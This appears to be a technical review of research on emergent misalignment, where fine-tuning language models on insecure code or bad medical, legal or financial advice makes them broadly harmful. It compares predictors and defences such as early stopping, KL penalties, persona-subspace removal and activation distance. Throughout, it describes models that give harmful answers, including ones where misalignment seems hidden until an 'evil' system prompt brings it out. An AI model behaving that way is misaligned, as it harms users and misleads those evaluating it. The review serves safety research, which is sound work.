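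However, the schedules may not have led to meaningfully different minima, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their conference slides. Cyclic schedules with the same learning rate had almost the same loss curves, and the cosine runs converged to similar losses despite early differences. The runs could all have ended in one region, or in separate regions that all produce broad misalignment.

They also did not measure sharpness. They suggest measuring it, and using it to control generalization, as future work. Their result therefore does not show whether the broad solution is flatter. It is evidence that changing the schedule is not an easy way to reach a narrow solution, at least for the one model and dataset they tested. Narrow behaviour is possible, since Kaczér and colleagues obtained it by mixing in selected harmless examples.

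### A choice of stopping point

A narrow model could be an earlier point in the same training run as a broad one, rather than a different minimum. Schreiber and Goldstein explored this possibility with twelve open models of 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained one version of each on insecure code and another on secure code for comparison, saving checkpoints during training. A judge model scored 720 sentence completions per model from 0 to 10 for alignment, and a model counted as misaligned if its insecure version scored significantly lower than its secure one.

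Seven runs ended up misaligned, and only two of the twelve models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds. For each misaligned run, Schreiber and Goldstein worked backwards from the end of training to the last checkpoint that did not differ significantly from its secure counterpart. They then measured how much of the final coding skill the model had already acquired by this "safe checkpoint".

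| Model | Coding skill acquired | Safe checkpoint, of 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, one seed | 87% | step 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, one seed | 100% | step 32 |
| Qwen3-235B, two seeds | 75% and 97% | steps 12 and 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, one seed | 98% | step 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, two seeds | 93% and 100% | step 8 both times |

The safe checkpoint had 93% of the skill on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from training past the point where the model has learned the task, and that stopping early can usually avoid it.

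"Safe" here means that the test found no significant difference, which does not show that there was none. One run of Llama-3.1-70B ended 0.99 points below its secure counterpart and counted as safe, with a p-value of 0.051, while a run of Qwen3-235B ended 1.02 points below and counted as misaligned. Some safe checkpoints may therefore already be somewhat misaligned. The three models that became misaligned on only one seed may also differ between seeds only in degree, rather than having reached two distinct solutions.

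If a training run produces a narrow model first and a broad one later, early stopping can keep the model narrow. We then need to predict how fast the trained skill and the general harm develop, rather than which of two competing minima training will reach. We can't predict these rates from the flatness of the final minimum, because the narrow model is not at that minimum.

Curvature could still matter by affecting how quickly the model learns each behaviour. In a quadratic loss, training covers a fraction $1 - e^{-ht}$ of the distance to the minimum along a direction of curvature $h$ by time $t$. Suppose the coding skill depends on a direction with curvature 1 and general harm on one with curvature 0.05, and the model has to move the same distance along each. At time 3, the model has 95% of the skill and 14% of the harm, and the loss has fallen 96% of the way to its minimum. The harm does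 not reach 95% until time 60. If the harm lay along a direction with curvature 1 instead, it would appear together with the skill, and early stopping could not separate them. So the relevant flatness would be that of the training loss along the direction of general harm, and finding that direction requires some knowledge of harmful behaviour outside the task.

Early stopping worked much less well for medical advice. All twelve models became misaligned, and no safe checkpoint came later than step 4. Schreiber and Goldstein say misalignment appeared after 39% of training progress on average, compared with 93% for code. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the medical figure is a share of the fall in training loss and the code figure is a share of coding skill. Measured in steps, misalignment still appeared much earlier with medical data. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this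 to the overlap between reckless medical advice and their questions about harm and safety.

Different kinds of broad behaviour can also appear at different times in one run. When DeepSeek-V3.1-Base learned insecure code with seed 200, its last safe checkpoint for general misalignment was step 36. Its last safe checkpoint for truthfulness, measured with questions that invite common misconceptions, was step 3, when the model had only 6% of the coding skill. Schreiber and Goldstein call the early pattern "Generalize-First" and the late one "Solve-Then-Generalize". A single sharpness value for the finished model could not explain both times.

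An early-stopped model may also be less narrow than it seems. Schreiber and Goldstein gave their models system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the model trained on secure code and 74% for the fully trained one. Under three such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time, compared with 21 to 27% for the model trained on secure code and 52 to 53% for the fully trained one. Stopping early seems to have mostly prevented the change in DeepSeek-V3.1, but in Qwen3-235B it may only have hidden the change.

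Other ways of preventing misalignment might only delay it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalizes selected internal features during fine-tuning. This prevented misalignment for one pass through the data, but it eventually returned when training continued. Someone comparing flatness after one pass could therefore mistake a run that is becoming misaligned more slowly for one heading to a different solution.

The same ambiguity affects experiments with lower learning rates. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, it kept 97.7% of the task performance, and the alignment gap between it and the secure model shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points. The low rate could have led to a narrower solution, or the model could have moved less far along the usual training path.

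### Holding training narrow with a KL penalty

A more direct way to keep a model close to its original behaviour is to penalize changes in its output probabilities. Kaczér and colleagues add a KL term to the ordinary training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With LoRA, we can easily get the original model's probabilities by running the model again with the adapter switched off. Kaczér and colleagues compute the penalty on the same data used for fine-tuning, so it directly opposes what the model learns from that data.

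As a result, the penalty reduced both the general harm and the bad medical advice in the medical experiment described earlier. The same happened with the three other datasets. Each cell of the table gives the share of misaligned answers within the training domain, followed by the share on general questions.

| Training data | No defence | KL penalty | 5% selected harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
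| Insecure code | 51.6% / 4.0% | 25.7% / 0.4% | 52.8% / 0.3% |
| Bad legal advice | 22.7% / 25.3% | 8.7% / 2.2% | 21.7% / 0.8% |
| Bad security advice | 16.8% / 26.3% | 6.6% / 2.0% | 18.2% / 1.3% |

Across all four datasets, the penalty cut general misalignment by about 90 to 92% and in-domain misalignment by 31 to 62%. The penalty could be selective, or the penalized model could have learned less of everything. In the second case, general misalignment could drop below the judge's threshold first because it was weaker to begin with. Comparing the penalized model with an ordinary run stopped at the same in-domain misalignment rate would help distinguish these explanations.

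The penalty can also block harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained models on algebra problems in which the usual operators had swapped meanings. The models solved 30 to 38% of these problems after ordinary fine-tuning, but at most 1% when trained with the penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, which the original model could not answer at all. Models answered 44.6% of them correctly with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

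*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) traces the trade-off in an experiment on malicious responses with a Qwen model. As the penalty grew, misalignment and task accuracy fell together:

| Method | Misaligned answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL penalty, λ = 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
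| KL penalty, λ = 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| Corridor regularization | 6.5% | 99.9% |

Corridor regularization penalizes one monitored internal quantity only when it drifts outside a band around its original value. It removed most of the misalignment without lowering task accuracy, so the trade-off between accuracy and alignment comes from the KL penalty and isn't evidence that the task requires misalignment. For a flatness test, it would also be better to compare the ordinary model with the corridor-trained model than with the KL-trained one, because their accuracy is equal, although their loss could still differ.

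A KL-trained model could look unstable for a reason unrelated to volume. Training with the penalty settles where the two gradients cancel:

$$\nabla L = -\lambda\,\nabla D_{\text{KL}}.$$

The ordinary training loss still slopes at that point unless both gradients happen to be zero. Removing the penalty therefore lets the weights move downhill at once, towards behaviour that the penalty had been holding back. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues saw something like this, with misalignment becoming general again after minimal training without the penalty. This result makes the penalty a fragile defence, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the narrow basin, because weights held on a slope move downhill when released, however wide the basin below is.

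### Differences in length and format

Some apparent findings about broad and narrow solutions may come from superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They also tried the reverse, starting and ending with safe answers. They used LoRA adapters of rank 1, the minimum, and rank 32, an ordinary size.

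Rao and colleagues found that most of the apparent rapid realignment in their first results disappeared when they made the safe and risky answers similar in length. In those first results, misalignment fell sharply after about 40 safe examples, and in the rank-1 runs it stayed low even when the model saw the risky data again. This might suggest that the aligned solution sat in a much more stable basin than the misaligned one, but the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones. With similar lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again. The trends were similar with bad medical advice.

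Length can distort sharpness measurements too, since the same rise in loss per token adds up to a larger total on a longer answer. Averaging over tokens corrects for this but can introduce another distortion, because the first few tokens often determine what an answer recommends, and they count for less in the average when the answer is longer. Rao and colleagues also found smaller gradients during training on safe answers, which they suggest may reflect some resistance to misalignment. If the safe answers were longer, averaging over more tokens might explain part of the difference. Gradient size matters for flatness because worst-case sharpness at a small radius is roughly proportional to it.

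Rao and colleagues also tested whether the path of the weights can be used to tell when a model becomes misaligned. At each checkpoint, they compared the direction the LoRA weights moved over the previous five steps with the direction they moved over the next five. Earlier work by Turner and colleagues had linked a sharp turn in this path to the onset of misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw one turn, around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with a change in behaviour. Later phases had many smaller turns, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. At least in this model, then, the shape of the training path alone is not a reliable sign of misalignment.

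The format of the data also has a large effect. Li and colleagues rewrote advice datasets as code, or code datasets as advice, while keeping the content the same. For instance, a question about donating blood became a function to complete. Changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average across the models and datasets they tested. If the broad model in a comparison learned from advice and the narrow one from code, a difference in their flatness could reflect the format alone.

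Measured breadth also depends on the length of the test questions. Studies disagree about whether mixing in harmless data prevents misalignment, and *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of this disagreement to the standard test questions. In its experiments on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights, making the questions longer substantially changed the rate of misaligned answers. The same model, with the same weights and flatness, could therefore count as narrow on one set of questions and broad on another.

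### What a fair test needs

A fair test of flatness needs a narrow model that has fully learned the narrow task. Most KL-trained models have not. The models that Kaczér and colleagues trained with selected harmless data come much closer, but their in-domain rates were measured on 30 held-out questions per dataset. If a model's answers to any one question are all much alike, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 questions. The broad model should also receive as many training updates as the narrow one, perhaps through further training on additional bad medical advice.

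The models must then have equal loss on the same held-out medical answers, with the harmless examples excluded. Researchers can save frequent checkpoints and interpolate to a common loss, as Sadrtdinov and colleagues did with image classifiers. Any remaining gap must be small compared with the difference in how much noise raises each model's loss. If noise raises the loss by 0.02 in one model and 0.03 in the other, an initial gap of 0.01 could hide or imitate that difference. Both models should also have trained long enough for the loss to level off, or the test will compare two stages of learning.

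Using the same loss for both models matters because adding harmless examples changes the shape of the training loss. The broad solution no longer fits all the data, so training can find the narrow one more easily. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* describes a similar effect, where a larger dataset removes the flattest minima and makes formerly sharp ones large enough to find. The narrow model could therefore be flat on its mixed training data and sharp on the medical data alone.

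Update length is harder to match, because shrinking the longer update would change the model's loss and behaviour. A better approach is to train many models and pair broad and narrow checkpoints with similar loss and update length, measuring length on the product $BA$ and not on LoRA's separate factors. If no such pairs exist, update length already separates the two kinds of model, and the remaining question is whether flatness improves on it as a predictor.

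The test should use three kinds of noise: equal noise on the merged weights, noise only in directions that LoRA can reach, and noise proportional to the update. If the broad model looks flatter under all three, the result is unlikely to come from a choice of units. If it looks flatter only when the noise is proportional to the update, the difference could arise even on a surface with the same curvature everywhere, as in the toy model with weights $a$ and $m$.

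Many seeds are necessary because one pair of models provides very little evidence. Even if the broad model is flatter in every pair, a two-sided test needs six independent pairs to reach the usual 5% significance level. Testing whether flatness tracks the degree of breadth requires more models. With 20 models and no real relationship, Kendall's $\tau$ would fall between about −0.32 and 0.32 in 95% of experiments, so only a fairly strong correlation would be distinguishable from chance.

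The researchers should also write down their prediction before anyone measures behaviour outside medicine. For diagnosis, they could choose one sharpness measure and one threshold using models trained on financial advice, then classify unlabelled medical models. For selection, they would have to use the original model or early checkpoints to forecast what share of seeds will produce broadly misaligned models. In both cases, they should fix the test questions and their lengths in advance. Otherwise, they could choose among several noise scales, layers and sets of questions, and some combination would probably appear to work.

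Finally, flatness should be compared with simply asking the model questions. If a model answers 20% of general questions harmfully, a sample of 20 independent answers will include at least one harmful answer about 99% of the time. Estimating sharpness takes many more runs of the model. The extra runs would be worthwhile if sharpness could detect misbehaviour that appears only after an unknown trigger, or forecast broad misalignment before the model shows any. A fair test should include both cases.

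## Predictors based on the data and the pretrained model

Sharpness measured on the medical data gives no direct information about the questions on which a broad and a narrow model differ. Other predictors compare those questions with the training data inside the original model, examine the pretrained weights, or measure how much fine-tuning has changed the model's outputs. Some can be used before fine-tuning starts.

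### Distance from the training prompts

Li and colleagues tested whether a fine-tuned model behaves worst on questions that the original model represents similarly to the training prompts. They fine-tuned six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, using twelve combinations of model and dataset. They started with 2,000 real user prompts and kept the 822 that a small model could answer harmfully when told to be evil.

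1. Run the original model on every training prompt, record its activations (the internal numbers that one layer passes to the next) at the prompt's last token, and average them into a single vector $c$.
2. Record the activations $h$ for each test prompt and compute its distance from the training prompts, $1 - \frac{h\cdot c}{\|h\|\|c\|}$.
3. Fine-tune the model, let it answer each test prompt, and have another model score the answers for evil from 0 to 100.
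4. Sort the prompts by distance, group them into bins of up to 20, and correlate distance with the average score in each bin.

The rank correlation averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The correlation was −0.07 for the original models, which means the pattern came from fine-tuning.

This figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single question. Li and colleagues report the correlation from the layer where it was strongest, although they found the pattern in many layers. Binning also removes most of the noise. If the score depends linearly on distance plus independent noise, averaging 20 prompts divides the noise variance by 20. The ordinary correlation across bins, −0.72, is then compatible with a correlation of about −0.22 across individual prompts, which means distance would explain about 5% of the variation. More of the variation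 may be predictable in principle, since Zhang and colleagues explained 20 to 50% of it with a model fitted to the original activations.

Distance might also be a proxy for how open-ended a prompt is. A model has more room to give a harmful answer when asked for life advice than when asked to translate a sentence. For the three advice datasets, more open-ended prompts did lie closer to the training data. For insecure code, open-endedness and distance weren't strongly linked, yet distance still predicted harmfulness, so open-endedness can't be the whole explanation. For bad medical advice, we would need to adjust the correlation between distance and harmfulness for open-endedness to know how much of it remains.

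The choice of distance measure also matters, much as the choice of units matters for sharpness. When Li and colleagues used straight-line distance instead of the angle between activation vectors, the correlation changed sign for Gemma-3-27B trained on insecure code. In that model, straight-line distance mostly measured the vectors' length.

Similarity between prompts may also help explain why data format matters. Rewriting advice as code roughly halved misalignment, and Li and colleagues point out that requests for advice are more like the usual test questions than requests to complete a function are. But distance predicts poorly when the meaning of the question stays the same. Adding random tokens to the end of a question changed the harmfulness score by 52 to 74 points on average, and distance had almost no correlation with these changes (−0.06 to −0.12). A direction fitted to the fine-tuned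 model's own scores had a much stronger correlation (0.53 to 0.75), but fitting it requires a model that has already become misaligned.

Distance also can't distinguish the broad solution from the narrow one, because it depends only on the prompts and the original model, and so is the same for every solution that training could reach. The calculation doesn't use the training answers, so the forecast would be the same for good and bad medical advice on the same prompts. When Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% harmless examples, general misalignment nearly disappeared, although the average training prompt can have moved only about a twentieth of the way towards those examples.

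### Using the answers as well

Zhang and colleagues report that Minegishi and colleagues compared training examples, including their answers, with a harmful direction in the model's activations and found that a shared geometry pushes the model's output in that direction. If this is right, removing the training examples closest to harmful features should reduce broad misalignment.

Nadaf used the first training step instead. He started with pairs of answers to unrelated questions, one misaligned and one aligned, and defined a margin $\mathcal M$ as the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. The first step of the Adam optimizer moves the weights in the direction $u = -\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)$, where $L$ is the fine-tuning loss. The predicted change in the margin is therefore proportional to

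$$R = \nabla\mathcal M \cdot u.$$

This value predicted which questions would show the largest changes in margin over 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. However, it mostly reflected how easily any training changes the answers to a given question, so it would be a poor way to rank datasets by danger. Relative to the sizes of the two vectors, $R$ was 0.0192 for insecure code, 0.0233 for harmless chat and 0.0316 for insecure code paired with the wrong prompts.

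The comparison worked better when the code was identical. The first step on insecure code raised the margin slightly more than the first step on the same code framed as educational, and the difference was about 7% of the increase common to both. But the judged answers of Nadaf's finished models did not differ as expected, so even a reliable difference at the first step may not predict the outcome.

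### The persona subspace

On the persona account, fine-tuning generalizes broadly when it changes the kind of character the model portrays. To look for such a character before fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once after their author was described as dangerously reckless and once after the author was described as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflects the description. Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sport and code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each domain. These four-dimensional subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. About 82% of their shared core lay outside a similar core for writing style.

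He then removed the subspace from the activations at every step of fine-tuning, so that later layers could not use it.

| Change during training | Broad misalignment | Adherence to the narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Subspace removed from the activations | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Subspace removed from the weight gradient | 26.6% | 0.819 |
| Only the part of the gradient inside the subspace kept | 11.5% | 0.507 |

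(The last two runs trained fewer matrices than the first two. Without any filtering, such a run had 26.7% broad misalignment.)

Removing a random subspace of the same size left misalignment at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. These results are good evidence that the persona subspace can cause broad misalignment in this model.

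With the subspace removed, the model no longer gave the bad advice it had trained on, so it had not learned the narrow task, and these results are not evidence of a narrow solution. Nadaf had required in advance that adherence stay within five points of its original value. Reckless advice on a single subject may already be an expression of the general persona, or the removal may have left the model unable to portray any bad adviser. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because both columns of the table come from the same alignment ratings, so anything that makes all answers more aligned lowers both.

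An intervention would show that breadth is a separable part of what the model learns if it removed the general harm but left the bad medical advice. The models that Kaczér and colleagues trained with selected harmless data come close to meeting this test, but nobody has tested whether they use the persona subspace for their medical answers. The subspace also carries only part of the behaviour after training. Removing it from an already misaligned model as it answered questions reduced misalignment by 36%.

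### Is there a shared misalignment direction?

Li and colleagues object that misaligned models don't all change in the same direction. For a given model, they computed the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned behaviour, then compared this direction across training sets. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the medical model lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

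These results conflict less with Nadaf's than they seem to. He found a common direction in three misaligned models that were all trained on advice, and Li and colleagues also found high similarity for advice. Two perpendicular directions can also lie in the same four-dimensional subspace, so a similarity near zero doesn't rule out a shared subspace. The increase to 15.3% is harder to reconcile with one common cause. A direct test would remove the persona subspace while training on insecure code, using a model that this training normally makes strongly misaligned.

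Li and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning differs from adopting an evil persona. Their evidence is that harmfulness declined with distance from the training data after fine-tuning (an average correlation of −0.75 for four models on all 2,000 prompts) but not when they told the original models to be evil (−0.08). However, the correlation under the evil instruction varied widely between models: it was −0.66 for Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma. The evidence against a persona account is therefore weaker than the average suggests, at least for Olmo.

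If a persona is involved, it may come from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted trait directions from early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and found that they could still steer the finished chat model. Wang and colleagues also saw emergent misalignment in models without safety training. Nadaf extracted the subspace from a finished chat model, so we don't know whether it formed during pretraining or later.

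### How pretraining chooses between solutions

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, work out exactly which solution fine-tuning reaches in a simple network. The network predicts $\sum_d \beta_d x_d$ from features $x_d$, and each coefficient $\beta_d$ comes from multiplying weights in two layers. After pretraining, they keep the first layer's weights, reset the second layer to a constant $\gamma$, and arrange the network so that its output starts at zero. Among all the coefficients that fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, gradient descent with tiny steps reaches those with the smallest total penalty $\sum_d q_{k_d}(\beta_d)$, where

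$$\sqrt{k_d} = 2c(1+\lambda)\left(1+\sqrt{1+(b_d/c)^2}\right)+\gamma^2.$$

Here $b_d$ is the feature's coefficient after pretraining, $c$ is the overall scale of the initial weights, and $\lambda$ is the relative scale of the two layers. The penalty $q_k$ has slope $\tfrac12\operatorname{arcsinh}(2\beta/\sqrt k)$, so a larger $k$ lowers the penalty for using a feature. Features that pretraining used heavily have a larger $k$.

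Suppose one feature responds to every request for advice and another only to medical ones. Both equal 1 on the medical data, so any coefficients that add up to 1 fit those data perfectly. Outside medicine only the general feature is active, and its coefficient is the amount of general harm. The total penalty is smallest where the two slopes are equal, which makes the coefficients proportional to their values of $\sqrt k$. With $\lambda = \gamma = 0$, and pretraining coefficients of 1 for the general feature and 0 for the medical one, the results are:

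| Initial weight scale $c$ | General coefficient | Medical coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If pretraining had used the medical feature instead, the two columns would swap and the model in the first row would be narrow. The medical loss is zero in every case. A sharpness measurement at the end of training cannot give this kind of forecast, because the forecast depends on which features pretraining had already strengthened.

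The theory has three extreme cases, in which the penalty becomes $\sum|\beta_d|$, $\sum\beta_d^2$ or $\sum\beta_d^2/|b_d|$. The first favours solutions that use few features, and only the third favours features from pretraining. Anguita and colleagues prove that a network can't have both preferences at full strength. A fourth, intermediate regime has some of each, and the relative scale of the layers helps determine whether a network is in it.

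A test on real images used a ResNet-18 classifier pretrained on 98 classes of photographs and fine-tuned on the remaining two, with fifty random splits. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy on new images, as the theory predicted, although the order of the individual settings was not always consistent. The theory is harder to apply to a chat model because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reset the last layer or start from an output of zero, and nobody has a list of the model's features with their pretraining coefficients. The image test also measured only success at the new task, not behaviour on other tasks.

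### KL divergence and forgetting

Broad misalignment may partly be forgetting, if fine-tuning erases safe behaviour that the model learned earlier. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The best predictor was the average KL divergence from the original model's outputs $\pi_0$ to the new model's outputs $\pi$ on the new task,

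$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x))\big].$$

A quadratic curve in this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.71$).

They compared it with other predictors in a small network trained to classify handwritten digits and clothing. Fine-tuning used only the digits, and any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit. The network could therefore reach the same accuracy with many different output probabilities.

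| Predictor of forgetting on clothing | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from original to new outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence from new to original outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Change in activations, L2 / L1 | 0.55 / 0.52 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

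The Fisher-weighted change is close to the overlap score from Springer and colleagues' work on alignment collapse. The Fisher-weighted change did much worse than KL divergence, even though Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on the old task. The list has no measure of sharpness, so it doesn't compare flatness with KL divergence.

They also manipulated the divergence directly. They calculated which perfectly accurate labeling was closest to the original network's outputs, then trained the network on it. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which caused less than ordinary fine-tuning on arbitrary correct labels.

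A short calculation shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original network. Suppose any even digit is a correct answer for an image of a 4, and the original network gives 50% to "4", 10% to "2" and 40% to odd digits. Reinforcement learning samples from these outputs and rewards the correct ones. Keeping only the correct answers and rescaling them gives 83% to "4" and 17% to "2", with a divergence of $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$ from the original. Training on the label "2" alone is just as accurate but gives a divergence of 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards reaches the closest correct solution. Their theorem uses the divergence from the new outputs to the old, while their best predictor uses the reverse direction.

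Later results are less consistent. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderately positive on one dataset and often negative on another. Each of those correlations used only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a clear link when training made random changes to the weights, but none under a reinforcement learning method that already penalized divergence.

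The pretrained model can also help predict which abilities fine-tuning will damage. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 7B chat model on chemistry text and measured its loss on 50,000 examples from its earlier chat training. Loss rose most on the examples on which the base model had the highest loss. If the same holds for safety, harmless answers that were already likely after pretraining should survive fine-tuning better than those the model learned only from safety training.

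For the two medical solutions, though, KL divergence on the new task has the same limitation as sharpness. If the broad and narrow models give the same probabilities on medical prompts, their KL divergence there is also the same, however much they differ on other subjects. Measuring the divergence on general questions would distinguish them, but that already requires testing the models outside medicine.

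### A prior over behaviours

The KL divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound compares two distributions over models rather than the outputs of two models. With the Gaussian prior used earlier, every difference in the weights increases this divergence, including differences that don't affect the outputs. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) put the prior over functions instead and noted that two distributions can be far apart over weights but close over functions.

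Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, make the relationship exact. They group together all weight settings that produce the same behaviour. The ordinary penalty then splits exactly into two parts:

$$D_{\text{weights}} = D_{\text{behaviours}} + D_{\text{within}}.$$

The first part is the KL divergence between the posterior and prior distributions over behaviours. The second is the divergence that remains among weight settings with the same behaviour, averaged over the posterior. The bound remains valid without this second part, and dropping it can greatly reduce the penalty. For example, a rank-32 LoRA adapter has at least $2^{32}\times 32!$ equivalent versions of each adapted matrix, because one can reorder its components and flip their signs. If the prior gives these versions equal probability and the posterior concentrates on one, this alone adds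 about 104 nats per matrix to the ordinary penalty.

Removing this penalty tightens the bound but doesn't help predict how broadly a model generalizes. Honavar and colleagues count models as equivalent if they differ only on inputs that never occur in the data distribution. If that distribution contains only medical questions, a broad and a narrow model that give the same medical answers are equivalent, so the tightest version of the bound can't distinguish them.

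A prior over behaviours could still be a useful forecast if it also covers general questions and links them to medical ones. If the prior treated every question independently, it would predict that learning bad medical advice changes nothing else, so every fine-tune would be narrow. Suppose instead that the changes in harmfulness on a medical question and a marriage question each have mean 0 and variance 1 under the prior, with a correlation of 0.6. Fixing the medical change at 1 then gives an expected change of 0.6 on the marriage question.

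Now add a harmless answer to another general question, fixing its change at 0. If that question has a correlation of 0.6 with the medical question and 0.8 with the marriage question, the expected change in the marriage answer becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\approx 0.19,$$

while the medical change stays at 1. A few well-chosen harmless examples can therefore make a model much narrower without weakening the trained behaviour, as Kaczér and colleagues observed. Distance to the average training prompt doesn't predict this. The calculation also shows which harmless examples should work best, namely those whose answers tend to change together with the answers one wants to protect.

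It also predicts the variation between runs. If different seeds behaved like draws from the posterior, the standard deviation of the marriage answer would be 0.80 without the harmless example and 0.58 with it, though that assumption is doubtful for such short training runs. Neither activation distance nor the KL divergence between outputs predicts this variation.

Researchers would have to measure the correlations in experiments other than the one they want to predict. They could fine-tune the original model on many small, unrelated datasets, record which answers change together, and use those correlations to predict the result of training on bad medical advice. If a single persona produced all harmful answers, the correlations would be similar across questions. But Li and colleagues' results suggest that they decline with distance, and Nadaf found that one misaligned model gave harmful answers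 to some questions almost half the time and to others never. The forecast would be worth the extra fine-tuning only if it predicted answers to new questions, and the effect of new harmless examples, better than activation distance does.
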